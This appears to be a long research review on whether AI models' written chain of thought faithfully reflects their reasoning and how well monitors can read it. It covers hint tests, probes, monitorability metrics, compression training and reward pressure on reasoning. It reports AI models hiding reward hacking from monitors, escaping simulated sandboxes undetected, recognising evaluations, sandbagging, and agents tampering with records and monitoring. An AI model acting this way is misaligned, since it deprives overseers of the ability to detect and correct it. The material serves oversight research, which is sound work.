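|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

One recall question asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident before R1 wrote anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first favoured the answer for Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and the text and the probe both changed to the right answer.

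On hard questions, R1's gap almost disappeared, but GPT-OSS's was still about half as large as on recall questions. So the text can still lag behind the activations on a hard task. Within the R1 family, smaller models showed a smaller gap on MMLU, probably because the same questions were harder for them.

Expressions of doubt seem fairly genuine. In texts where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in its other texts. But the researchers found no consistent relation between when a model wrote such a sentence and when its activations changed. An overseer can therefore take frequent backtracking as a sign of uncertainty, but can't tell from a particular "wait" when the model changed its mind.

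A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model is using it or has settled on an answer. The forced answers add evidence, because on recall questions the model itself could often give its final answer early. It may still be sensible for the model to keep checking an answer that is probably right, as people do in exams. But the text is misleading if it implies that the model has no likely answer yet.

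The same caution applies to longer tasks. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes to predict whether a coding agent's future edits would work. The probes did better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. The agent might have been representing a plan it hadn't written down, but the probes might also have detected how hard the task was, which would be enough to do better than chance.

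### Changing the unspoken steps

Anthropic's work on a "workspace" goes further, because the researchers change what they find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> ÷ ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>

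Here *h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the activation vector in layer ℓ at position *t*, and *h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> is the vector in the last layer at the same or a later position. *J* describes how a small change in layer ℓ usually affects the model's output. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than one text. Multiplying an activation vector by *J* and converting the result into word scores as the model does at its last layer gives a ranked list of words the model is ready to output.

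For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list included the unspoken word "spider". Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, much as swapping Texas for California changed the answer in Anthropic's earlier experiment. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its lists showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers before it had written anything.

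The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest words at each position in Sonnet 4.5. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions from memory, but it failed almost completely on two-step questions when they did this across many layers. On school mathematics problems, the suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written steps hold results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its workspace. This is some of the best evidence that written steps help produce the answer, because the experiment disrupts the model's internal reasoning and the text makes up for much of the loss.

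The workspace can also hold things that never appear in the text. In safety tests, the lists included "leverage" and "manipulation" when neither was explicit in the output, and sometimes "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed the words connected with being tested, some models behaved worse, so an overseer who read only the text would have missed a reason for their good behaviour.

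The method is approximate. It finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the workspace to the thoughts people can report, as opposed to brain activity they can't, such as the control of posture. The evidence from the swaps doesn't depend on that comparison. A set of outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

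### Is the text more reliable when the model needs it?

If a model can't do a task silently, it has to do some of the work in its text, so the text should be most reliable on those tasks. The editing and activation tests mostly support this. Models relied more on their text for longer sums, and R1's text kept pace with its activations on hard science questions but lagged behind them on recall questions.

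In Anthropic's hint test, models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. This seems to contradict the claim that written steps reveal more of a model's real reasons when the task is harder, but a hint that gives the answer is just as easy to use on a hard question. A model may need thousands of tokens to solve a chemistry problem and none to copy "the answer is A". To test the claim properly, researchers have to use hints that are hard to use.

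For METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), researchers collected 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers that were nearly impossible to guess, and tested each model only on the ones it had failed in all ten attempts. They wrote 131 clues. Some gave the answer directly, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin sentence and adding 4,002. If a model solved a problem when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

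For each clue, they also measured how often the model could work it out without writing anything. If the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, they called the clue trivial, and if it succeeded at most 1% of the time, they said the clue required a chain of thought. The three clues they had copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model.

In 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought to use, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. Even then, the model may have solved the problem without the clue. Professional testers also spent 119 hours writing prompts to make the models hide their reasoning, including one that told the model to talk like a caveman and claim to feel the answers from trees and stars. The models could hide their use of easy clues, but they still showed their working when the clues were hard.

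These numbers strongly support the claim for calculations. But METR's prompts pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often, and METR tried to produce concealment only by prompting, not by training. The result also applies only to what a model can't do silently at the time of the test. GPT-6 Astra could probably work out silently many of the clues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to work out in writing.

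### Why a necessary calculation can hide a motive

METR's near-perfect result depends on what it calls relaxed faithfulness. A text passes if it either shows every major step or says that the model used a clue. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2. In one of METR's invented examples, the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This text passes because it shows all the arithmetic, even though it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. Under a strict definition, which requires the text to mention the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

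The models had to write out the arithmetic because it takes several dependent steps. They didn't have to say why they were doing it, because a model can choose the clue over an honest attempt within one forward pass. That choice, like the patient's sex in Bürger and colleagues' medical diagnoses, can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

A motive can also influence many steps of the reasoning, none of which looks wrong. Macar and colleagues collected chains of thought for 40 questions, in which a model followed a professor's wrong hint without mentioning it. They gave the model the first part of each one without the hint and let it finish the reasoning 100 times. The more text they included, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had affected which facts the model recalled and how often it stopped to reconsider. The word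 "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning.

A small bias at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose a chain of thought contains 41 choices, each of which favours one of two answers, and the model picks the answer that most of them favour. If each choice is a coin toss, the model picks each answer half the time. If a hint raises the chance that each choice favours the hinted answer to 55%, the model picks that answer about 74% of the time, though on average only two more of the 41 choices favour it. A researcher can detect this bias by comparing many texts written with and without the hint, but not by reading a single text.

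Macar and colleagues used a comparison like this to study hiring decisions. They gave the model Qwen3-8B the same CV for an IT job under four names, suggesting a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Models almost never mention race or sex in such reasoning. But the name affected how likely the model was to mention particular points about the candidate, and these points affected whether it offered an interview. For instance, describing a candidate as overqualified often led to a rejection. An overseer could confirm that the candidate had held a more senior job without learning why the model mentioned it more often for one name than for another.

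In this case the text at least partly produces the decision, and an editing test would probably show that, but the text doesn't contain the reason for the bias. If the job were harder to assess, the model would have more to write but still no need to mention the name.

### How much METR's reply settles

METR argues that overseers need only enough information in the text to reveal bad behaviour, a much lower standard than a complete and honest account. To test this, the researchers gave a second model only the problem and the first model's reasoning, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. The second model caught 99.3% of the cases where it had, with few false alarms, and did almost as well when the clue was trivial. Reasoning can therefore fail a hint test and still reveal that the model used the clue, for instance because the answer appears without enough working to support it.

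This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the hint tests that written reasoning is useless. Anthropic didn't draw that conclusion, and noted that its tasks may have been too easy to require a chain of thought. But METR's test made it easier than usual to detect when the model had used a clue. The problems were too hard for the model to solve honestly, so an honest attempt would have looked very different from a solution based on a clue. METR also acknowledges that the runs with and without clues used different kinds of prompts, and the detector may have responded to that difference. On an ordinary multiple-choice question, a model can write a plausible argument for the hinted answer, which gives the reader much less evidence that it used the hint.

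METR also accepts that simple behaviour, such as flattery or bias in reading CVs, may leave no trace in the text. Its argument is more convincing for sabotage or deception that takes several steps to plan. Even then, an overseer may see the steps without learning the plan's purpose. Seeing the steps is often enough to block the action, but not to predict what the model will do in a different situation.

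## How well a monitor can read a model's reasoning

METR's standard only requires a chain of thought to help a monitor answer a specific question, such as whether the code a model is about to submit cheats on its tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 and skips that step when it writes out a long multiplication. The text is not completely faithful, but any monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. A text can also contain everything that matters in a form the monitor can't understand. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model, and a model's score means little unless we know which monitor produced it.

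### What the reasoning adds to the prompt

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define monitorability mathematically, using four variables:

- *X* is the prompt.
- *Z* is the chain of thought.
- *O* is the output, meaning the final answer or action.
- *Y* is the property that the monitor looks for, such as cheating. It has to depend only on the output and the prompt.

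They imagine an ideal monitor that knows exactly how the model behaves. They define the uplift from reading the reasoning as this monitor's accuracy with the prompt and the chain of thought, minus its accuracy with the prompt alone. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of its attempts at a coding task. With only the prompt, the monitor does best by always guessing "honest", and is right 70% of the time. If the reasoning always reveals the cheating, a monitor that also reads it is right every time, so the uplift is 30 percentage points.

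The uplift depends on how much information the reasoning carries. The conditional mutual information between the reasoning and the output is

*I*(*Z*;*O*|*X*) = *H*(*O*|*X*) − *H*(*O*|*X*,*Z*)

where *H* is uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the output for someone who knows only the prompt, and the second is what remains once that person has also read the reasoning. Four equally likely outputs amount to 2 bits of uncertainty, and two amount to 1 bit.

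A chain of thought can carry a lot of this information and still be useless to a particular monitor. Imagine a model whose program is equally likely to be honest or to cheat, and equally likely to use a loop or a recursive function. That makes four possible kinds of output, or 2 bits. If the reasoning always mentions the loop or the recursion but never the cheating, reading it removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the output and none about whether the model cheated. Anwar and colleagues split the total in two:

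*I*(*Z*;*O*|*X*) = *I*(*Z*;*Y*|*X*) + *I*(*Z*;*O*|*X*,*Y*)

The first part is the information the reasoning gives about the property, and the second is the information it gives about everything else. In this example, they are 0 bits and 1 bit. The monitor can gain something from the text only if the total is positive, but a positive total isn't enough, because all the information may be in the second part.

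A model that can solve a task only by writing out its steps therefore meets the necessary condition, but its text can still leave out the property, as the medical diagnoses left out the patient's sex.

Anwar and colleagues also prove that the uplift is at most √(2 × *I*(*Z*;*Y*|*X*)), with information measured in nats instead of bits. If the reasoning carries only 0.005 nats of information about cheating, reading it can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The limit is useful only when there is little information, because at 0.5 nats it allows an improvement of 100 points.

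The definition leaves out motives that don't show in the output. Two models could give the same answer to a question, one by calculating it and the other by copying a hint, and *Y* would be identical for both. Hint tests are designed for such cases.

### Why a real monitor uses less than the text contains

Suppose a model writes that it will "handle the two cases shown". A monitor might not realise that the model is about to hard-code the answers to the two visible tests. It might also understand this perfectly well and not count it as cheating. Anwar and colleagues call the first kind of mistake the information gap and the second the elicitation error. They measure each as the average distance between the monitor's probabilities and the correct ones, and prove that

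loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

where the loss is relative to the ideal monitor.

Today's models can do little reasoning in a hidden code, so Anwar and colleagues expect most failures to be elicitation errors. For instance, a monitor may accept a plausible excuse for suspicious program code. A larger monitor, or one that thinks for longer, should make fewer of these mistakes.

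If a model reasoned in a private code, the information gap would matter more. In theory, the best reader would be a copy of the same model, because it could predict exactly what the model was likely to do next. But an overseer would have to trust the copy's report, and whatever led the model to obscure its reasoning might also affect how the copy judges that reasoning.

### Three kinds of test

The most widely used measurements come from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December. The suite has 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, which fall into three types:

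| Type | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something that alters the model's behaviour, for instance by adding a hint | That the change influenced the model |
| Process | Set a problem with few possible solutions, which experts list in advance | Which solution the model used |
| Outcome-property | Set a task whose result has a property they can check, such as cheating | That the result has the property |

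The outcome-property tests come closest to what an overseer does in practice. An intervention test can show that a model mentions what influenced it, but the influence may be harmless.

OpenAI's score, g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = share of real cases flagged × share of clean cases left alone

A monitor that flags 90% of the cases of misbehaviour and leaves 80% of the clean cases unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. When misbehaviour is rare, a monitor that flags nothing would still score highly on simple accuracy.

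Intervention tests are harder to score, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. The hint must then account for at least

(0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75

of the hinted answers, though nobody can say which ones. A monitor therefore gets full credit for catching real cases if it flags at least 75% of them. In the version of this score that Wang and colleagues use for looped models, a monitor that flags 60% would get 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8.

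This calculation can go wrong when the intervention has no real effect. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and at first kept every question on which the behaviour seemed more common with the intervention. About half of the questions with no real effect could pass that check by chance. When they did, the monitor lost points for missing an influence that didn't exist.

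Guan and colleagues fixed this by splitting the runs, using 60% to check whether the effect is clearly larger than chance and the other 40% to calculate the score. If fewer than 10% of the questions pass the check, OpenAI doesn't report a score. The change removed an apparent fall in monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) late in one training run. The researchers read the samples and found that many of the wrong answers late in the run were ordinary mistakes, so there was little sandbagging for the monitor to find.

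### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions and final outputs. Most leading models were fairly monitorable. The clearest exception was a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where monitorability was very low.

Models also became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI found this by comparing models at different effort settings. Anthropic's hint test compared different answers at the same setting, and the texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. The two results are compatible, because letting a model write more can give a monitor more evidence overall, even if a particular long text is an elaborate justification for a copied answer.

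Larger monitors generally did better, and reasoning models monitored better when they thought for longer. In a test on the model o4-mini, extra thinking helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and the answer.

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. A small model reasoning at length could often nearly match a large model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation the small model needs to answer, or a slight loss of ability, a "monitorability tax". But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

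Reinforcement learning seemed to do little damage to monitorability at that point. In two large training runs, monitorability rose early on and then stayed roughly level. OpenAI warned that much larger runs could give a different result. It also noted that models may recognise the tests, and that researchers have fewer cases of misbehaviour to detect when models behave better.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

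Less than a year later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a substantial decrease in how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the model's chain of thought contains, according to the technology news site The Stack. Astra often writes less than earlier models and omits or weakens the evidence that a monitor needs. In Guan and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a problem of missing information, which a better monitor could do little to fix.

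Astra can also control its reasoning text much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% and Sol 16.1% on controllability, the ability to follow instructions about what the chain of thought should contain. In March, OpenAI found that leading reasoning models were poor at this and considered that reassuring for safety. A high score shows that a model can shape its reasoning when told to, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

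Forkast also states as fact that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a looped design, and links this to less legible reasoning. Wang and colleagues treat the design as speculation and mention a competing explanation, that more capable models make fewer mistakes along the way and so need to write less. OpenAI measured the fall in monitorability but didn't show that loops caused it.

### What the UK institute found in December

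*Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems might weaken. AISI has since tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One set of tests measured whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The Chinese news site ifeng.com reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

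In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can access and do. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs. The newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT and from an undisclosed developer, reached 32%.

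The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. This makes sense for measuring the monitor, which can only catch attempts that happen. Undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show how often the released model would escape. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated series of actions.

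This experiment shows what overseers would have to work with if they could no longer read a model's reasoning and had only its actions. It suggests that capable models are making that fallback less reliable too. It does not directly measure how readable Mythos 5.2's reasoning is.

Models may also behave differently when they think someone is watching. In 96% of runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. A developer that measures monitorability without telling the model about the monitor could therefore overestimate how much the text will reveal once the model is told.

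AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Do loops make a model harder to monitor?

Wang and colleagues tested the architectural explanation by changing only the number of loops in two small open models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, which normally run their layers four times but can run them more times. They used eight tasks whose prompts contained a cue that could decide the answer, such as a user's correct guess. A monitor checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged using the cue.

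With more loops, monitorability fell on three of the eight tasks when the researchers told the models to hide this influence. These are the scores for Ouro-1.4B:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. On most tasks, the models were about as accurate with eight loops as with four, and neither accuracy nor the length of the text fully explained the drops in score. In some examples with more loops, the user's guess appeared in the text only as a check on an answer the model had supposedly reached without it.

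The size of these drops is uncertain. Wang and colleagues ran each question only four times per condition and kept the questions where the guess seemed to help at all three loop settings. That requirement removes some lucky results, but they used the same runs to select questions and to score them, whereas Guan and colleagues now use separate runs. Wang and colleagues' logic task also started with only 50 questions.

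Wang and colleagues then compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were generally harder to monitor, though differences in training make the comparison less precise. Together, the results suggest that extra loops can make hidden influences harder to detect on some tasks, but that a looped design doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor overall. These results can't establish what happened with Astra, which is far more capable than either Ouro model.

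### Monitoring reasoning without words

With latent reasoning, there may be no text for a monitor to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that wrote out their steps, models that reasoned in vectors, and models that answered immediately. All were versions of a small Llama model with about a billion parameters. The monitors had to detect whether a hint giving the correct answer had changed the model's answer.

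Some of the models couldn't use such hints at first. On school mathematics, one latent model's accuracy even fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models to use hints, which raised this model's accuracy with a hint to 94.5%. They then compared several kinds of monitor:

- One read whatever text the model produced.
- Another read a translation of the latent vectors into words.
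- A third, a probe, looked for signs of the hint in the activations where the model gave its answer.

The probe was the most consistent monitor across tasks and kinds of reasoning, so the activations showed the hint's influence even without written reasoning. Monitors that read written reasoning could match the probe in mathematics, but not on common-sense questions. Training a monitor on the translated vectors closed the gap in mathematics, but again not on common-sense questions.

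In mathematics, the steps have to lead to the answer. To find how long it takes to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day, a model should calculate 3 × 400 = 1,200 pages and then 1,200 ÷ 20 = 60 days. If its working mistakenly gives 50 but it still answers 60 because of a hint, the mismatch shows that the answer didn't come from the working. On a common-sense question, a model can easily write a justification that fits the hint.

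The text was also more useful to monitors in mathematics, where it helped the model more. Before the training on hints, written steps raised accuracy in mathematics from 25.5% to 61.9%, but lowered it on the common-sense questions from 68.3% to 62.9%. This fits the idea that reasoning is easier to monitor when the model needs it, though two tasks are not much evidence.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in their experiment, the task and the access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. That is encouraging for developers, who can inspect activations, but it helps outside overseers less if they receive only text. The probe learned from many labelled examples of one simple behaviour that the researchers had trained into the models. Developers won't have a comparable set of examples for a kind of sabotage they have never seen. Even with hints, the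 monitors for common-sense questions did worse on a new set of questions, while those for mathematics mostly maintained their performance.

### The dispute over relying on Astra's reasoning

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI relies on Astra's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour even though the company reports that this has become harder to do. Monitoring the chain of thought is a central part of OpenAI's safety strategy, and several sections of Astra's system card (the safety report published with a model) use it as key evidence that the model behaves well. If the chain of thought now omits more incriminating details, finding fewer of them is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

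OpenAI points out that most of the worrying results come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in a code within ordinary text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Axios writes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

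It is fair to distinguish what a model can do under instruction from what it tends to do. But according to The Stack, the system card reports that Astra can reduce detection when someone only tells it about the monitoring, without asking it to evade anything. Astra can also do much longer tasks without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could, so "little reasoning" now covers more than it used to.

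OpenAI's claim that Astra breaks fewer restrictions is most convincing where the evidence comes from the model's actions, because the critics' objection applies to evidence from its reasoning. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

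Real incidents offer some support for OpenAI's position. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own actions and to weaken monitoring, but that their reasoning remained transparent in these cases. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. These incidents are a biased sample, though, because investigators are more likely to find cases in which the reasoning revealed what the agent was doing.

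Some people at OpenAI were openly concerned about the decline. Tomek Korbak, then a member of its technical staff and the first author on the 2025 joint monitorability paper, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". Korbak also said the company would investigate the decline and try to reverse it.

### Who has to report a decline?

In the joint paper, Korbak and colleagues ask developers to track how monitorable their models are and report the results. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but a position paper by employees doesn't commit their companies to anything.

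In a more specific promise, Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI will report monitorability results in the system cards of its future leading reasoning models, as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. OpenAI has also added results to the cards of four earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and released most of its test datasets so that other developers can use them. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. Without common tests and monitors, though, nobody can tell from such statements which developer's models have lost more monitorability.

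The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring companies to report when a model's reasoning becomes harder to read. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which should cover developments that affect how well safeguards work. One example in the code is a chain of thought that becomes less legible to people. Reasoning that is readable but omits more of the evidence would seem to belong in the report too, since it also weakens a safeguard. The code doesn't prescribe a test or a minimum score.

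## Training that moves reasoning out of the text

When a chain of thought becomes shorter or harder to follow, the developer's training is often the cause. The model may now do some steps internally, skip them and guess, or write them in words that a monitor can't interpret. An overseer needs to know which has happened, because a probe may be able to find steps that the model does internally, but not steps that it skips.

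The tests used to study faithfulness can help to separate these cases:

| Test | Steps moved inside | Steps stopped | Text harder to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on problems that need the steps | About the same | Lower | About the same |
| Deleting or replacing the remaining text | Little effect | Little effect | Accuracy falls |
| Searching the activations for the missing results | Present, even without the text | Absent | Present while the model reads its own text |

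Steady accuracy after the text is deleted doesn't show that the reasoning has become internal, because accuracy would also hold up if the deleted text had been padding. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) compared a model's behaviour under an ordinary prompt with its behaviour when told to reason step by step and when told not to. Their score is high when the ordinary behaviour looks more like step-by-step reasoning. But the unadjusted score was also high for one-step sums and for recalling numerical facts, which involve hardly any reasoning, and they don't treat a high score as proof of hidden reasoning.

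### Length penalties and compression

Under a length penalty, training tends to keep the text that helps the model get the answer right. A monitor may need other text. Suppose a coding model earns its reward by passing two visible tests, and writes this before its program:

1. The tests use the inputs 3 and 5 and expect 12 and 30.
2. Nothing checks any other input, so I can skip the general formula.
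3. Return 12 for 3 and 30 for 5.

Suppose a model's chance of passing is 20% before it writes anything, 70% after the first sentence, still 70% after the second, and 95% after the third. The second sentence uses tokens without raising the chance of passing, so even a tiny length penalty favours leaving it out, although it is the clearest evidence that the model is cheating.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that deliberately penalizes some steps more than others. If an answer is longer than the median correct answer to the same question, the method subtracts reward for the excess, mostly from the steps that contributed least. This protects necessary calculations better than a uniform penalty, but in the example most of the penalty would fall on the second sentence.

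Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured what compression does to GPT-OSS-120B. The model answered each science question eight times. If all eight answers were correct, any answer longer than the median earned

reward = 1 − (length − median length) ÷ (longest length − median length)

Length affected the reward only when all eight answers were correct. For example, if the median length is 600 tokens and the longest answer is 1,000, an 800-token answer gets a reward of 0.5 and the longest gets 0, the same as a wrong answer.

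Another model then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer) and from 0 to 4 for legibility. The monitorability score is the square root of their product.

| | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reasoning length, GPQA | 681 tokens | 315 tokens | 230 tokens |
| Monitorability, GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
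| Monitorability, AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Accuracy, GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | 78.6% | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy, AIME | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

The model cut two thirds of its text, but its monitorability score fell by only about 0.3 points. That small drop probably understates what a monitor loses. Coverage concerns the reasoning needed to reach the answer, so a chain of thought could lose the sentence about skipping the general formula and still get a perfect score.

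The accuracy figures suggest that the model stopped doing some of the reasoning. It lost 19 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, even though the compression training used only science questions. If it had done the missing steps internally, it should have kept most of that accuracy. It lost only three points on MMLU-Pro, where the missing text may have been unnecessary or the model may have done those steps internally.

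Anwar and colleagues also looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The share of chains of thought on GPQA-Diamond with at least one such passage fell from 42% before compression to 37% afterwards, while the average chain shrank from 71 sentences to 24. If training had removed only padding, the important passages should have become denser, but their density fell from 29% to 26%. The drops in both percentages are within the margin of error, so they only hint that training removed useful reasoning as well as padding.

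A simpler penalty did much more damage to a smaller model. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-1B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.005 for every token. After 50 training steps, its average response to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. It also did worse on three other sets of problems.

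The size of the penalty explains why training went that way. The average reward rose from about 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.15 at the start to 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.21 at the end, even though the model gave a third fewer correct answers. This is another case in which the reasoning mostly stopped.

Setting a target length doesn't solve the problem, because a model can fill the space with repetition, according to the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries. Under a fixed penalty on length, a short text may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Continued pressure to shorten the text eventually removed the reasoning phase faster than the model could learn to keep its suggestions tied to the input. In a separate test, the developers altered the remaining token to find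 out whether it carried any meaning or only marked the switch to the output.

Compression may also make the remaining text easier for a model to control. In Anwar and colleagues' tests, the model followed instructions about the content of its reasoning 3.2% of the time before compression and 9.1% after. The rate rose partly because shorter text has fewer chances to break a rule, but it was still 6.1% after correcting for length.

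### Rewards applied to the reasoning

A developer who finds signs of cheating in a model's reasoning could penalize those signs during training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what the developer intended. GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by reading the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model. Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward helped under light training pressure, but under strong pressure a model could learn to keep cheating while revealing less in its reasoning. The researchers therefore advise against putting strong pressure on the reasoning.

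Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task succeeds 30% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.3. A cheating attempt always passes the tests, and it earns 1 unless the monitor flags it, in which case it earns 0. If the monitor flags every cheat that the model mentions in its text and misses the rest, open cheating earns 0 and silent cheating earns 1. Training then favours silent cheating over honest work once the model happens to try it. To reverse this, the monitor would have to catch more than 70% of the silent cheats.

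In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that a monitor that works early in training can later stop detecting reward hacks. Their alternative to penalizing detected hacks, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, this could prevent both the hacks the monitor had caught and those it had missed, but they tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

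Google measured the effect of pressure on the reasoning in a small training run of its own, which was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, features of solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong.

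If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in the text would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor reading this model's reasoning would therefore still have found signs of most hacks, though a search for hacking terms would have become less effective by a larger margin.

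In a comparable run in which the thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But the figures don't establish what happened to the missing reasoning. The model may have decided to hack without writing about it, or described the hack in less recognisable words.

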